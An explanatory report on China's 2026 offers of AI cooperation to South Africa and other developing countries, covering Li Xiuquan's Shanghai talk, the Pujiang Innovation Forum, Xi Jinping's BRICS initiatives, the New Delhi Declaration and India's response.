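# China's 2026 offer of AI cooperation to South Africa and the Global South

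## Why is China offering AI cooperation to developing countries?

In September 2026 the Chinese government offered developing countries cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI): models that anyone can download, training, shared data and a role in writing international rules for the technology. A Chinese government researcher made the case for the offer to a South African delegation in Shanghai, and days later President Xi Jinping did the same with BRICS leaders at their summit in New Delhi. Very little of the offer was new, because Chinese diplomats had been presenting versions of it since October 2023, at first as principles and later, slowly, as promises that outsiders could check.

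BRICS is a group of emerging economies whose name comes from the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In 2026 it has eleven full members, the other six being Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It decides by consensus, so a Chinese proposal becomes the group's position only if every other member, including India, accepts it. Its declarations are not binding, so each government then chooses whether to act on them.

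"The Global South" refers to the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, though there is no agreed list of which countries belong. China counts itself among them, so it presents its help as "South-South cooperation", the diplomatic term for exchange between developing countries, rather than as aid from a rich country to poor ones.

### Who has the models, the machines and the skills

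International statistics mostly group countries by income, and China falls in the upper-middle group, so including it often makes figures for "developing countries" look better. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* finds that high-income countries hold 17 percent of the world's population and account for 87 percent of notable AI models, while low- and middle-income countries other than China and India hold 48 percent of the population and account for less than 1 percent of the models. China and India together must therefore account for roughly an eighth, which is nearly all the notable models from outside high-income countries. A government in Africa or Latin America that wants a capable model has to get it from elsewhere and has few suppliers to choose from.

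Computing power, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs, is about as unevenly distributed. By the bank's count, high-income countries had 77 percent of the world's capacity in co-location data centres (buildings whose owners rent out space to many customers) in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries, including China, had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. This is only a rough guide to AI, since many data centres just store files and host websites. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips through customs records, offers a closer measure. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the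 rest of the world share less than a fifth.

Africa is at the low end of that distribution. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports on a study by the Africa Data Centres Association, the industry's trade body. The continent has about 20 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity. Its working data centres draw 360 megawatts, with another 238 megawatts under construction and a further 656 announced. Completing all of these projects would roughly triple Africa's capacity, but the association expects the continent's share of the world total to stay the same because other regions are building just as fast. The association has an interest in more construction, but the World Bank's near-zero figure for low-income countries is consistent with its findings.

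South Africa has 55 data centres, more than any other African country, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run facilities there. So the delegation that went to Shanghai came from a country that American suppliers already serve, unlike most of its neighbours.

Money to build data centres may not be the main constraint. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) cites the suspension of a flagship project in Kenya as an example of plans that run ahead of the electricity grid. It argues that control of power, minerals and governance matters more to African AI than computing power itself, and reports that only 5 percent of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need.

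Developing countries are also short of people with digital skills. In 2023, according to the World Bank, 66 percent of people in high-income countries had basic digital skills, compared with 38 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 21 percent in lower-middle-income countries and fewer than 5 percent in low-income ones. Advanced skills are scarce everywhere, held by just under 10 percent of people in high-income countries and under 1 percent in low-income ones. Employers in poorer countries want these skills. Vacancies listing AI skills grew by 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2 percent in high-income ones. The bank names emigration and weak courses as causes of the shortage. Emigration is a reason for some caution about any training offer, because a course in China helps South Africa only if the graduates return and stay.

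The national AI strategies of developing countries share two priorities, economic growth and economic security, according to Sharma and Munga's *South-South AI Collaboration* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Economic security here means owning more of the inputs to AI at home and depending less on foreign technology companies. Most of these governments want tools in local languages for farming, clinics, schools and public offices, which they can usually build by adapting a model that someone else has trained. Few are trying to build the world's most advanced models.

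Whether developing countries can adapt an AI model depends on how its maker releases it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and run the model on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet on the developer's terms. Chinese officials usually call open-weight models "open source", although the companies that make them often withhold the training data and code. Open-weight models give developing countries access to the technology, but don't relieve the shortage of machines to run it on.

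### What China promised between 2023 and 2025

The earliest relevant text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a short statement of principles that Xi put forward in October of that year. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It calls for countries to share AI with the public on open-source terms, for developing countries to have more say over the rules, and for talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also objects to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It names no country, but this reads as a complaint about American limits on chip sales to China. The Initiative commits China to little. It says that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the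 countries they sell to, but it promises no money and sets no dates.

The following summer China took the theme to the UN General Assembly. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311, began as a Chinese draft and passed without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors. Capacity building means training people and strengthening institutions so that a country can use, adapt and regulate AI itself. The United States also backed the resolution, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, even while China's ambassador was attacking a proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI.

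The resolution won such wide agreement partly because it requires so little. It covers only non-military AI. It "encourages" states to increase training, finance and technical help, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves owners of technology free to refuse. The members noted both the benefits and the potential risks of open models, a balance missing from the Chinese initiative of the year before. The only firm instruction was for the UN Secretary-General to report, using existing resources, on the problems developing countries face.

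China's own pledges came that September, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024). The plan has five goals and ten actions. In nine of the actions, China or its government states that it "is ready to" do things such as develop infrastructure with other countries, set up joint laboratories, cooperate on models for health care and agriculture, and build language and data resources. These statements set no targets. In the other action, the government states that it "will" hold short and medium-term training programmes for other developing countries, but not how many or by when. The only promise with both a number and a deadline is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. When the plan came out, China had already held one such workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, for nearly 40 countries.

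In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should expand AI cooperation with the Global South in particular. According to *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, an analysis from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, he asked officials to work on joint research and training, shared computing power and data, and a network of experts from developing countries who would help write technical standards. China's September 2026 offer is similar.

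On 26 July 2025, three months after the Politburo session, the organisers of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, published the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. It is broader than the 2024 plan and commits China to less. Its thirteen points range from clean power to technical standards and address "all parties". The passage on capacity building encourages "leading countries in AI" to provide infrastructure, laboratories, safety-testing platforms and courses. China is clearly one of those countries, but it set itself no target. The plan also calls for cross-border open-source communities and for exploring a global mechanism for sharing data. Xi raised both themes in New Delhi fourteen months later.

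### The reasons Beijing gives

The fullest official explanation is a speech by the foreign minister, Wang Yi, who launched the 2024 plan at the United Nations. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) began with the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and called AI a common asset of humanity. Wang said AI "should not and must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony" and that countries should not "erect walls" or decouple. He wanted the rules to come from a body within the UN framework where every state takes part. He presented helping poor countries use AI and giving them a vote on its governance as a single policy.

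State media add a practical argument, that Chinese AI suits poorer countries because it is cheap and undemanding. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) cites World Bank and African data-centre findings on the global gap and gives examples, including a Cambodian pilot project where drones feed shrimp and sensors monitor the water. Xinhua reports that farmers there have more than tripled their yearly income per hectare. It does not say how this was measured or how much of the gain came from the AI, so the example illustrates Beijing's case but is weak evidence for it. The general point about cost is easier to accept, since the World Bank also recommends "small AI", meaning affordable tools that run on everyday devices. The Bank also considers open-source technology a way for developing countries to adapt AI to local conditions without building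 it from scratch.

Outside analysts attribute further motives to Beijing. MP-IDSA, for example, argues that spreading Chinese models makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology and gives Chinese firms new data, testing grounds and a competitive edge abroad. It also argues that this spread softens the effect of US export controls and gives China leverage over international standards.

China's shortage of advanced chips probably also helps explain why its offer leads with AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Sending advanced chips abroad leaves fewer for Chinese companies, while sharing another copy of a published model costs its developer almost nothing.

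### July to November 2026

- 17 July: Xi speaks at the opening of WAIC in Shanghai, and China offers developing countries 5,000 AI training places. The same day China's economic planning agency and other departments issue a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power, talent and standards, as set out in Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). It encourages countries to build international open-source communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).
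- 17–20 July: during the conference China launches the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai; MP-IDSA counts 29 signatories at the launch.
- By late August: ministers from around the Asia-Pacific, meeting in the Chinese city of Chengdu, call for the promotion of open-source AI models.
- Early September: a Chinese government researcher presents the case for cooperation to a South African delegation in Shanghai.
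- 12 September: BRICS leaders adopt the New Delhi Declaration.
- 13 September: Xi proposes a BRICS AI open source community.
- 27 October: Epoch AI publishes its estimate that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China.
- 6 November: the same group estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

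## What did China offer South Africa in Shanghai?

Li Xiuquan presented China's case in Shanghai at a conference on open science on 11 September 2026. Li directs a research centre at the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government research institute. Li spent most of the talk describing things China was already doing, and the rest inviting other countries to join in. Li announced no treaty, made no new commitment to South Africa, and had no ministry's budget to commit.

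The fullest account is *South Africa: China Seeks Deeper AI Cooperation With Global South* (2026), which allAfrica republished from SAnews, the South African government's news agency. The article cites no documents, so its claims depend on Li's statements.

### The conference and the forum

South Africa helped found the open-science programme behind the conference. Open science means making research papers, data and software free for others to use. *High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation in Open Science Convenes* (Liu, 2026) traces the programme to the November 2024 summit of the G20, a group of major economies, where Xi announced an initiative by China, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. A year later the four partners launched an action plan, whose six aims include sharing research data and building capacity in developing countries. South Africa will host the next conference.

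Li's audience was wider than the South African delegation. Li spoke in a parallel session of the conference, in which officials from Brazil, the African Union and UNESCO also took part. Blade Nzimande, South Africa's minister of science, technology and innovation, probably missed the talk, since SAnews' *SA eyes stronger science partnerships at China innovation forum* (2026) gives that evening as his arrival time in China.

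South African official Anneline Morgan, who manages overseas bilateral cooperation at Nzimande's department, asked other countries to help remove the financial and institutional barriers that keep researchers in poorer countries from reading and publishing research. She also asked open-science platforms to give African indigenous knowledge more recognition, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: Make Scientific Data More Accessible for Developing Countries* (2026). Free Chinese datasets might help a little with access, but researchers would still have to pay journal fees.

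The conference led into the 19th Pujiang Innovation Forum (some reports spell it "Pujian"). China's science ministry and the Shanghai government have run the forum every year since 2008, according to Xinhua's *South African delegation to attend Pujiang Innovation Forum in China* (2026). The ministry and Shanghai's science commission had named South Africa Country of Honour, the first African country in that role. The role came with a national pavilion and many speaking slots for the delegation of researchers, companies, universities and civil-society groups. Nzimande was cautious about the outcome, telling South African journalists on arrival, "Possibly, some positive things are going to come out of that."

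### Li's talk, point by point

Li said that Chinese research teams had released leading AI models that were efficient and used comparatively little energy, and were making them open source for the rest of the world. A university in Pretoria could download these models before Li spoke. Li did not offer South Africans computing power to run the models or engineers to help adapt them. Chinese developers decide for themselves what to publish, so Li could not guarantee that they would keep releasing open-source models.

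Li said that about 30,000 datasets, including sets for training models, were publicly available to AI institutions and government agencies. This was also an existing resource. Its usefulness in South Africa would depend on the datasets' languages, subjects and licences, which allAfrica does not report.

Chinese scientists have trouble using their own country's data. Three days after Li's talk, Shanghai launched a platform with 6,255 scientific datasets from 1,550 projects. *How Can Scientific Data Be Shared and Used?* (Qin, 2026) reports that Yang Jinlong, the president of Tongji University, warned at the launch that having data does not make it usable. Yang said that laboratories store their results in different formats and that many failed experiments go unrecorded. At the same event, six Chinese national data centres signed cooperation agreements with 14 foreign universities, institutes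 and international organisations. Qin names Britain, Russia and Canada among the countries involved, but not South Africa.

On training, Li said China had already run exchange programmes with the United Nations and partner countries to build AI skills, and many more under the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure and investment abroad. Li did not say how many South Africans had taken part, or promise them future places. The most specific item was a three-year programme on AI, human resources and scientific capacity, but it is for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so South Africa would not benefit.

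Li also mentioned a Belt and Road AI Innovation Action Plan, which China had already released. Without a budget or a list of projects, it is hard to know what South Africa could ask for under it. Li named unmanned systems, intelligent equipment and "intelligent societies" as further areas for international work, but gave no projects for these either.

Li then said that security and development "must advance in tandem". He said China had introduced governance rules, principles for responsible AI, ethical guidelines and interim regulations for generative AI, which produces text or images. South African officials could borrow from these when drafting their own rules. But they are domestic measures, and Li did not guarantee that they would protect users abroad.

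Finally, Li called on developing countries to help shape international AI governance instead of passively receiving the technology, and invited participants to share their experience. Xi had taken the same position in 2023. South Africa had already accepted a version of the invitation in July as a founding member of WAICO, the new intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai.

### What the two science ministers agreed

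A firm promise would more likely have come from Yin Hejun, China's minister of science and technology, who met Nzimande in July and again in September.

The July meeting took place during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The ministers discussed cooperation on AI, quantum computing, cybersecurity, astronomy and other space research. SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed shared laboratories and research centres, public and youth outreach, and exchanges of young scientists. The South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026) records that they committed to widening their cooperation to include AI and quantum technology. This is a political commitment, and neither article mentions money or a timetable. People's Daily Online's *South Africa,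 China strengthen AI and scientific cooperation* (2026) describes South Africa's renewed support for WAICO as a key outcome of the meeting, but this was something South Africa gave China.

Nzimande told the Pujiang forum on 12 September that the two countries would pursue closer collaboration, and he listed the fields in almost exactly the words SAnews had used for the July meeting. In SAnews' account of the speech, *Global South must co-own technologies of the future* (2026), he names no AI project that had started since that meeting.

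Nzimande's speech was more pointed about what South Africa wanted. He said developing countries should be "co-creators of knowledge, co-designers of technology and co-owners" of future industries, and complained that "certain nation-states" were turning science into a weapon. He wanted scientific partnerships to produce measurable opportunities, and told South Africa's universities, research councils and innovation agencies to use the forum to set up joint laboratories, research programmes, training and business partnerships. He also admitted that South African inventions often stall at the prototype stage because inventors can't find finance or buyers. Inventions from a joint AI laboratory could stall for the same reasons.

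Yin told the same audience that closer relations between China and South Africa had created more opportunities for scientific cooperation. SAnews' *China seeks deeper science and innovation cooperation with SA* (2026) reports that China's spending on research and development had passed 3.92 trillion yuan, about 2.8 percent of its economy. A joint programme with South Africa would therefore cost China comparatively little. Yin also spoke about risks, including privacy breaches and data abuse.

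Yin's promises were to the world in general. China would build joint laboratories and cooperate on technology transfer and science parks with Belt and Road partners, and it would work with other countries on common regulations, technical standards and ethical norms. *2026 Pujiang Innovation Forum Opens* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the organisers launched or announced at the opening, none of it with South Africa: a research programme and a data-sharing platform for the Yangtze delta, a catalogue of scientific journals, and an understanding between Shanghai and UNESCO on an alliance of innovative cities.

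Shanghai's acting mayor, Zhu Zhongming, came closest to making an AI offer specifically to South Africa. When he met Nzimande on 12 September, Zhu said he hoped for closer ties in AI development, application and international governance. Nzimande replied that South Africa would like to work with the city on AI, quantum computing, biomedicine, science parks and science museums. *Zhu Zhongming Meets South African Minister Blade Nzimande* (Wu, 2026) describes the meeting but mentions no signed agreement.

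Speaking for South Africa at the end of the trip, Mlungisi Cele, the top civil servant in Nzimande's department, said he was pleased with the size of the delegation, the exposure for South African researchers and the status of Country of Honour, which he said meant that South Africa "was almost co-hosting this event". SAnews' *SA hails successful showing at China innovation forum* (2026) reports that the ministers also reviewed progress on a 2025 memorandum of understanding and the follow-up it needed. Neither Cele nor the Chinese organisers reported a new agreement with South Africa, a budget or a joint AI project.

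### Agreements before and after the forum

China and South Africa didn't need a new treaty to work together, because the science and technology agreement they signed in 1999, when Nelson Mandela was president, still governs their cooperation. Their work has since spread to health, traditional medicine, astronomy, forestry, palaeontology and energy research. The two science ministries also fund joint projects through a Joint Research Programme, according to the South African Government's *Deputy Minister Nomalungelo Gina heads to China*.

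The Chinese and South African space agencies work together on earth observation, disaster management and ocean monitoring, and they have a joint laboratory for spatial information. The laboratory's South African co-director, Abel Ramoelo, argued at the open-science conference for wider use of satellite data in government, industry and public services.

From 2023 the two governments signed new documents almost every year. Nzimande signed a memorandum on science and innovation during Xi's state visit in August 2023, as Science Business' *South Africa and China enhance cooperation in science, technology and innovation* (2023) reports. In September 2024 the countries raised their relationship to an "all-round strategic cooperative partnership" and named AI, the digital economy and new energy among its priorities.

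iAfrica, a news site, reported that a 2025 meeting between Nzimande and Yin had led to a separate AI agreement, but did not give its terms. On the same trip, Nzimande's department signed a letter of intent with the Chinese technology company Huawei. If the ministers already had an AI agreement in 2025, their decision in July 2026 to add AI to their cooperation suggests that the earlier agreement had produced little.

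The memorandum that the ministers reviewed in Shanghai also dates from 2025, when South Africa chaired the G20. It is probably the one on large international science projects that the two ministries signed around the time of the G20 research ministers' meeting in Tshwane that September. If so, it has little to do with AI models. Later that year, South Africa's deputy science minister, Nomalungelo Gina, signed another memorandum in Beijing to expand exchanges of young scientists, according to the South African Government's *Deputy Minister Nomalungelo Gina signs an MoU with China's Chen Jiachang*.

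The first concrete plan for AI in South Africa came two months after the forum. On 11 November 2026 Gina met China's vice minister of science and technology, Zhang Guangjun, in Wuhan, and they discussed setting up an Artificial Intelligence Talent Development and Innovation Centre in South Africa. The centre would train people, work with Chinese institutions and build the country's capacity to innovate. In *South Africa (SA), China widen cooperation in artificial intelligence*, South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation describes the work as preparatory and expects a Chinese technical team to visit for a first assessment. The department gives no budget, site or opening date.

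The centre is a better test of China's intentions than anything Li said, because outsiders will be able to see whether it opens, who pays for it and how many people it trains. The centre may not have been the main purpose of Gina's trip. Before she left, her department said the talks would focus on space information technology, digital health care and smart hospitals, according to Xinhua's *South Africa to deepen sci-tech cooperation with China* (2026).

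Chinese and South African scientists met again in Pretoria on 2 December, at a dialogue for about 100 people during the annual Science Forum South Africa. Ma Jianquan, a researcher at an institute under the China Association for Science and Technology, suggested developing affordable AI for South Africa's many languages and its industries. Such AI would suit the country's needs better than a general-purpose model. Ndivhuwo Luruli of South Africa's National Research Foundation, which funds research, stressed the need for long-term funding and more investment in exchanges of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, as Xinhua's *Chinese, S. African scientists seek closer research ties to address shared challenges* (2026) reports.

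## What did Xi Jinping propose at the BRICS summit, and what did the leaders adopt?

The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the BRICS leaders in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. Xi made proposals on AI in speeches on both days. The leaders adopted their joint declaration on the first day, so it does not show what they thought of anything Xi first proposed on the second.

### 12 September: WAICO and AI for industry

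On the first day Xi named four areas in which BRICS should be a "pioneer", and put innovation, mainly AI, ahead of peace, cultural exchange and the reform of global governance. Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026) reports that he invited BRICS countries to take an active part in WAICO, the AI body China had launched in Shanghai two months earlier. At least five of the eleven BRICS members (China, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) had already signed its founding agreement, so the invitation was mainly for the others. Each government can join without the agreement of BRICS as a group.

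Xi also proposed an initiative that Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) calls the "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation". "New industrialisation" is the Chinese government's term for modernising industry with digital technology. Xi said China was willing to work with the other members on research, applications and closer supply chains, but he named no project, budget or deadline.

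Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech contains two passages missing from its English report. In one, Xi said China was building an international centre for cooperation on AI applications, for BRICS members and other countries. A centre might be more useful than the industry initiative, because China can build one without anyone's consent and outsiders can check whether it opens. Xi didn't say where it would be, who would run it or what it would offer.

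In the other passage, aimed at Washington, Xi said that "decoupling" would not stop BRICS countries from developing, and that a "small yard, high fence" would only confine its builders and divide the world. American officials had used that phrase for strict export controls on a small number of advanced technologies. India and the United Arab Emirates, which buy American AI chips, have little reason to join the complaint.

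### 13 September: five initiatives

Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026) contains the five initiatives Xi proposed on the second day. The table separates what China can do alone from what it needs others for.

| Initiative | What China said it would do | What depends on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Lead in setting up a BRICS AI open source community, support cooperation on large language models, hold AI seminars and courses | Developers who contribute models, data or code |
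| Trade and investment | Host a BRICS forum on trade in services in 2027 | A partnership of special economic zones with an "intelligent portal" and coordinated policies |
| Digital industry | "Push for" a BRICS digital ecosystem cloud platform, hold digital skills training | Agreement to set up the platform and put data on it |
| Smart manufacturing | Help to build smart factories and develop standards | Companies that want the factories, governments that accept the standards |
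| Engineers and young scientists | Launch a youth exchange programme | An alliance for training engineers, and mutual recognition of their skills |

Xi announced no funding for any of the five proposals and named no body to manage them. He gave a date only for the trade forum, the proposal least related to AI.

China could deliver most of the open-source initiative on its own by gathering existing Chinese models on one site and running some courses. As with Li's offer in Shanghai, the models alone would add little. Help with "developing and applying" language models would add more, particularly if Chinese engineers worked with local ones to adapt a model to Amharic or isiZulu. Xi didn't say who would get such help, which models the community would carry, under what licences, or whether they would stay available. Beijing was weighing limits on China's open models at the time.

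The promise of courses is also hard to measure. Xi didn't say whether the BRICS courses would add to the 5,000 training places China had offered in July or count towards them. He said the Global Development Initiative, which China had launched five years earlier, had produced more than 2,000 projects, trained more than 200,000 people and benefited over 120 countries. Those figures are for development work in general, and Xi gave no separate number for AI.

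For a country short of computing hardware, the cloud platform could matter more than the models. A cloud service runs software on another organization's servers, so a health ministry could use a large model without buying chips. But Xi presented the platform as support for the digital economy in general and did not promise computing power for AI. He also did not say who would own the servers or which country they would be in. Governments would need to know both before putting public records on the platform, because ownership and location affect which countries' courts and security services can demand the data.

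The manufacturing and engineering initiatives depend even more on other countries. China can send experts to help with a factory, but each government decides which technical standards to accept. Mutual recognition of engineers' skills would usually involve professional bodies and licensing laws in every participating country. The youth exchange is simpler, and China could start it next year, but Xi did not say how many places it would have.

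It isn't clear which countries could take part. Hindustan Times reports that Xi spoke in the summit's outreach session, which brings in governments from outside the group. BRICS also has a second tier of "partner countries", and the main BRICS declaration of 2025 lists ten, including Nigeria, Uganda, Malaysia and Vietnam. When Xi described the open source community, he spoke of BRICS countries and did not say whether partners could join it.

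### A "community" in English, a "zone" in Chinese

The official English text says China will set up an open source "community". The Chinese text, printed the same day by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, uses *zhuanqu* (专区), which means a special zone or a dedicated section. It can equally describe a section of a website or an area with its own policies. Xi's speech did not use *shequ* (社区), Chinese programmers' ordinary word for an open-source community. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) followed the Chinese meaning by using "zone".

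The choice of word affects what other members might expect. The English "community" better suits a project that Brazilian or South African programmers help to run, since contributors to a software community often get some say in how it works. A "zone", the Chinese term, can be run by its owner alone. If that term is more accurate, Beijing may be planning something as modest as a BRICS page on an existing Chinese hosting site, with models, manuals and courses. Both versions come from Chinese state sources, so the difference is not a foreign journalist's mistranslation. It may just mean that Beijing had not yet settled the design.

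### The AI passages of the New Delhi Declaration

The leaders' declaration is much less specific about AI than Xi's speeches. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhu, 2026), an English summary of the declaration, has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders recognise its "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. In Xinhua's fuller Chinese summary, the leaders call the use of AI for growth and social welfare essential to a fair and prosperous future, especially in the Global South. They also acknowledge the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, together with its high-level meeting on AI governance, and credit it with strengthening international cooperation.

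The leaders also welcomed the start of work at a BRICS centre for industrial competences. The centre is a joint venture with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, where members share their experience of using AI in manufacturing. The leaders praised a BRICS working group for its work on smart factories, standards and training, and agreed to explore cooperation between special economic zones. Xi's manufacturing and trade initiatives the next day therefore built on work that the other members had already accepted.

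The leaders were less receptive to China's suggestion for a BRICS digital ecosystem cooperation network with an information portal. They "noted" it, which in diplomatic drafting means recording a proposal without supporting it. The cloud platform that Xi proposed a day later sounds like a more ambitious version of the same idea, although he didn't connect the two.

The leaders came closer to Beijing's position on sanctions. In the full Chinese text, they condemned unilateral coercive measures that break international law, particularly economic sanctions, and said that such measures deepen the digital divide. China had made a similar complaint about AI supply in 2023. But the paragraph does not mention chips or export controls, so members that rely on American suppliers could accept it.

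### How the 2025 statement differed

A year earlier, in July 2025, the leaders had adopted a separate statement of several pages on AI governance under Brazil's chairmanship. It takes positions on subjects that neither summary of the 2026 text mentions, including copyright, jobs, education, biased systems and the environmental impact of AI. The leaders said that "ultimate authority and oversight" should rest with humans. They also asked for caution over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people across most tasks. They warned that if only a few actors controlled such systems, the result could be "new forms of technological dependence".

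The 2025 statement already supported open-source development, "in line with national policies and priorities". The leaders wanted open models that were specialised and used few resources, which would suit countries with little computing power. They also wanted cooperation on access to "critical components", which would presumably include chips. Xi's initiative addressed open-source development, where China is best able to contribute, but he offered the other members nothing on components.

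The two summits also treated institutions differently. In 2025 the leaders put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, gave regional and other forums a complementary role, and said that countries must avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs". They planned to work together on two UN projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. A member that wanted to keep WAICO out of the 2026 declaration could have cited this statement, which China had agreed to. China could have replied that an organisation open to developing countries complements the UN. The non-binding statement is vague enough to support either argument.

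### Did Xi fail to win over the other leaders?

Some of the first Western coverage reported that Xi's pitch was rebuffed. In *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, published on the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote that it "did not carry the room". Stan's reason was that the declaration did not mention the pitch and instead called for cooperation on access to AI resources "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability".

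The declaration's omission of the open source community is weak evidence of the leaders' views on it, because Xi proposed the community on Sunday, the day after they adopted the declaration on Saturday. Officials normally negotiate such texts for weeks beforehand, so the declaration could have mentioned the community only if Chinese diplomats had raised it earlier.

The word "instead" is also misleading, because the leaders were repeating a position they had held for four months, since before they heard Xi's proposal. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports that the text from the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi in May already described AI as an opportunity for growth and sustainable development and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible.

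WAICO's absence is harder to explain away. By September the organisation was two months old, and nearly half of the BRICS members, or possibly more, had signed up. Neither Xinhua summary mentions it, and a Chinese state agency is unlikely to have left out an endorsement. The leaders praised other Chinese programmes by name, including the removal of tariffs on goods from 53 African countries and the Kunming fund for biodiversity. On AI, they acknowledged the Shanghai conference where China had launched WAICO, but apparently not the organisation itself.

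That looks like a compromise. BRICS works by consensus, so one reluctant government could have kept WAICO out. India is an obvious candidate, but this is a guess, and China may not have pushed to include it. The omission suggests that China lacked unanimous support for WAICO. It doesn't show that most leaders disliked Xi's ideas, especially since several of their countries had already joined WAICO.

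### India's path between Washington and Beijing

India was host and chair, and it is the member best placed to build its own AI. On the day of Xi's second speech, *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), in the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran, reported that India had not yet responded. Modi did warn at the summit against turning technology and minerals into weapons. His warning could apply equally to American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals needed for motors and electronics.

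India had set out its own approach in February, when it hosted an AI summit in the same city. That summit also produced a "New Delhi Declaration", separate from the BRICS one. Participants said in it that AI would fulfil its promise only if humanity shared the benefits, and they organised future cooperation under seven headings, including skills, wider access and trustworthy systems (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Because the principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026), the text was easy to sign, and 88 countries did so, including the United States and China (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The European Union backed the declaration, although none of its members has signed WAICO's founding agreement.

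Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) called Xi's proposal a reminder of why India favours a "third way" between Washington and Beijing. India wants poorer countries to have more access to computing power, data and models, as China says it does, but it is also spending public money on computing infrastructure and Indian models through its IndiaAI Mission. A Chinese-led platform could save Indian developers work, though depending on it would defeat part of the mission's purpose.

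*China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that the Indian Express saw a possible alternative to the closed systems of American companies, while the Times of India raised concerns about security and dependence. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the Indian organisation Future Shift Labs, had argued in the Hindustan Times that swapping Western suppliers for others would not by itself give a country technological sovereignty.

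The Hindu was warmer towards cooperation. Its 15 September editorial, as summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, argued that joint open-source work could make countries less dependent on unpredictable American AI policy and help spread AI for defence against attacks. The editorial also described India as taking a middle path, because it had not joined the protests against American-led models and wanted to shield AI development from national rivalries.

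Chinese analysts were unsure that India would take part. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Deng that open-source models were among the most feasible places to start, because Indian developers could adapt them to local needs instead of beginning from scratch. Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies at Zhejiang International Studies University, warned against expecting much soon, citing political mistrust, the gap in technical ability and India's frequent security reviews of Chinese technology and investment. Those reviews were still in place even though Xi and Modi had just reaffirmed in New Delhi that their countries should be partners, not rivals.

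Open-weight models let India avoid a clear answer, because Indian companies can use them without their government joining anything. The government would have to decide whether to join a shared cloud platform or adopt common technical standards, and India's doubts about data and dependence are strongest for those two.

### After the summit

By early December there was no public sign that the open source community had a managing body, a budget or a list of founding members. The main BRICS follow-up on AI came from parliaments. On 27 October, representatives of the members' legislatures, meeting in New Delhi, backed equitable access to AI for the Global South (IANS, *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026). Their support may help a government that wants to fund AI cooperation, but it doesn't commit any government to do so.

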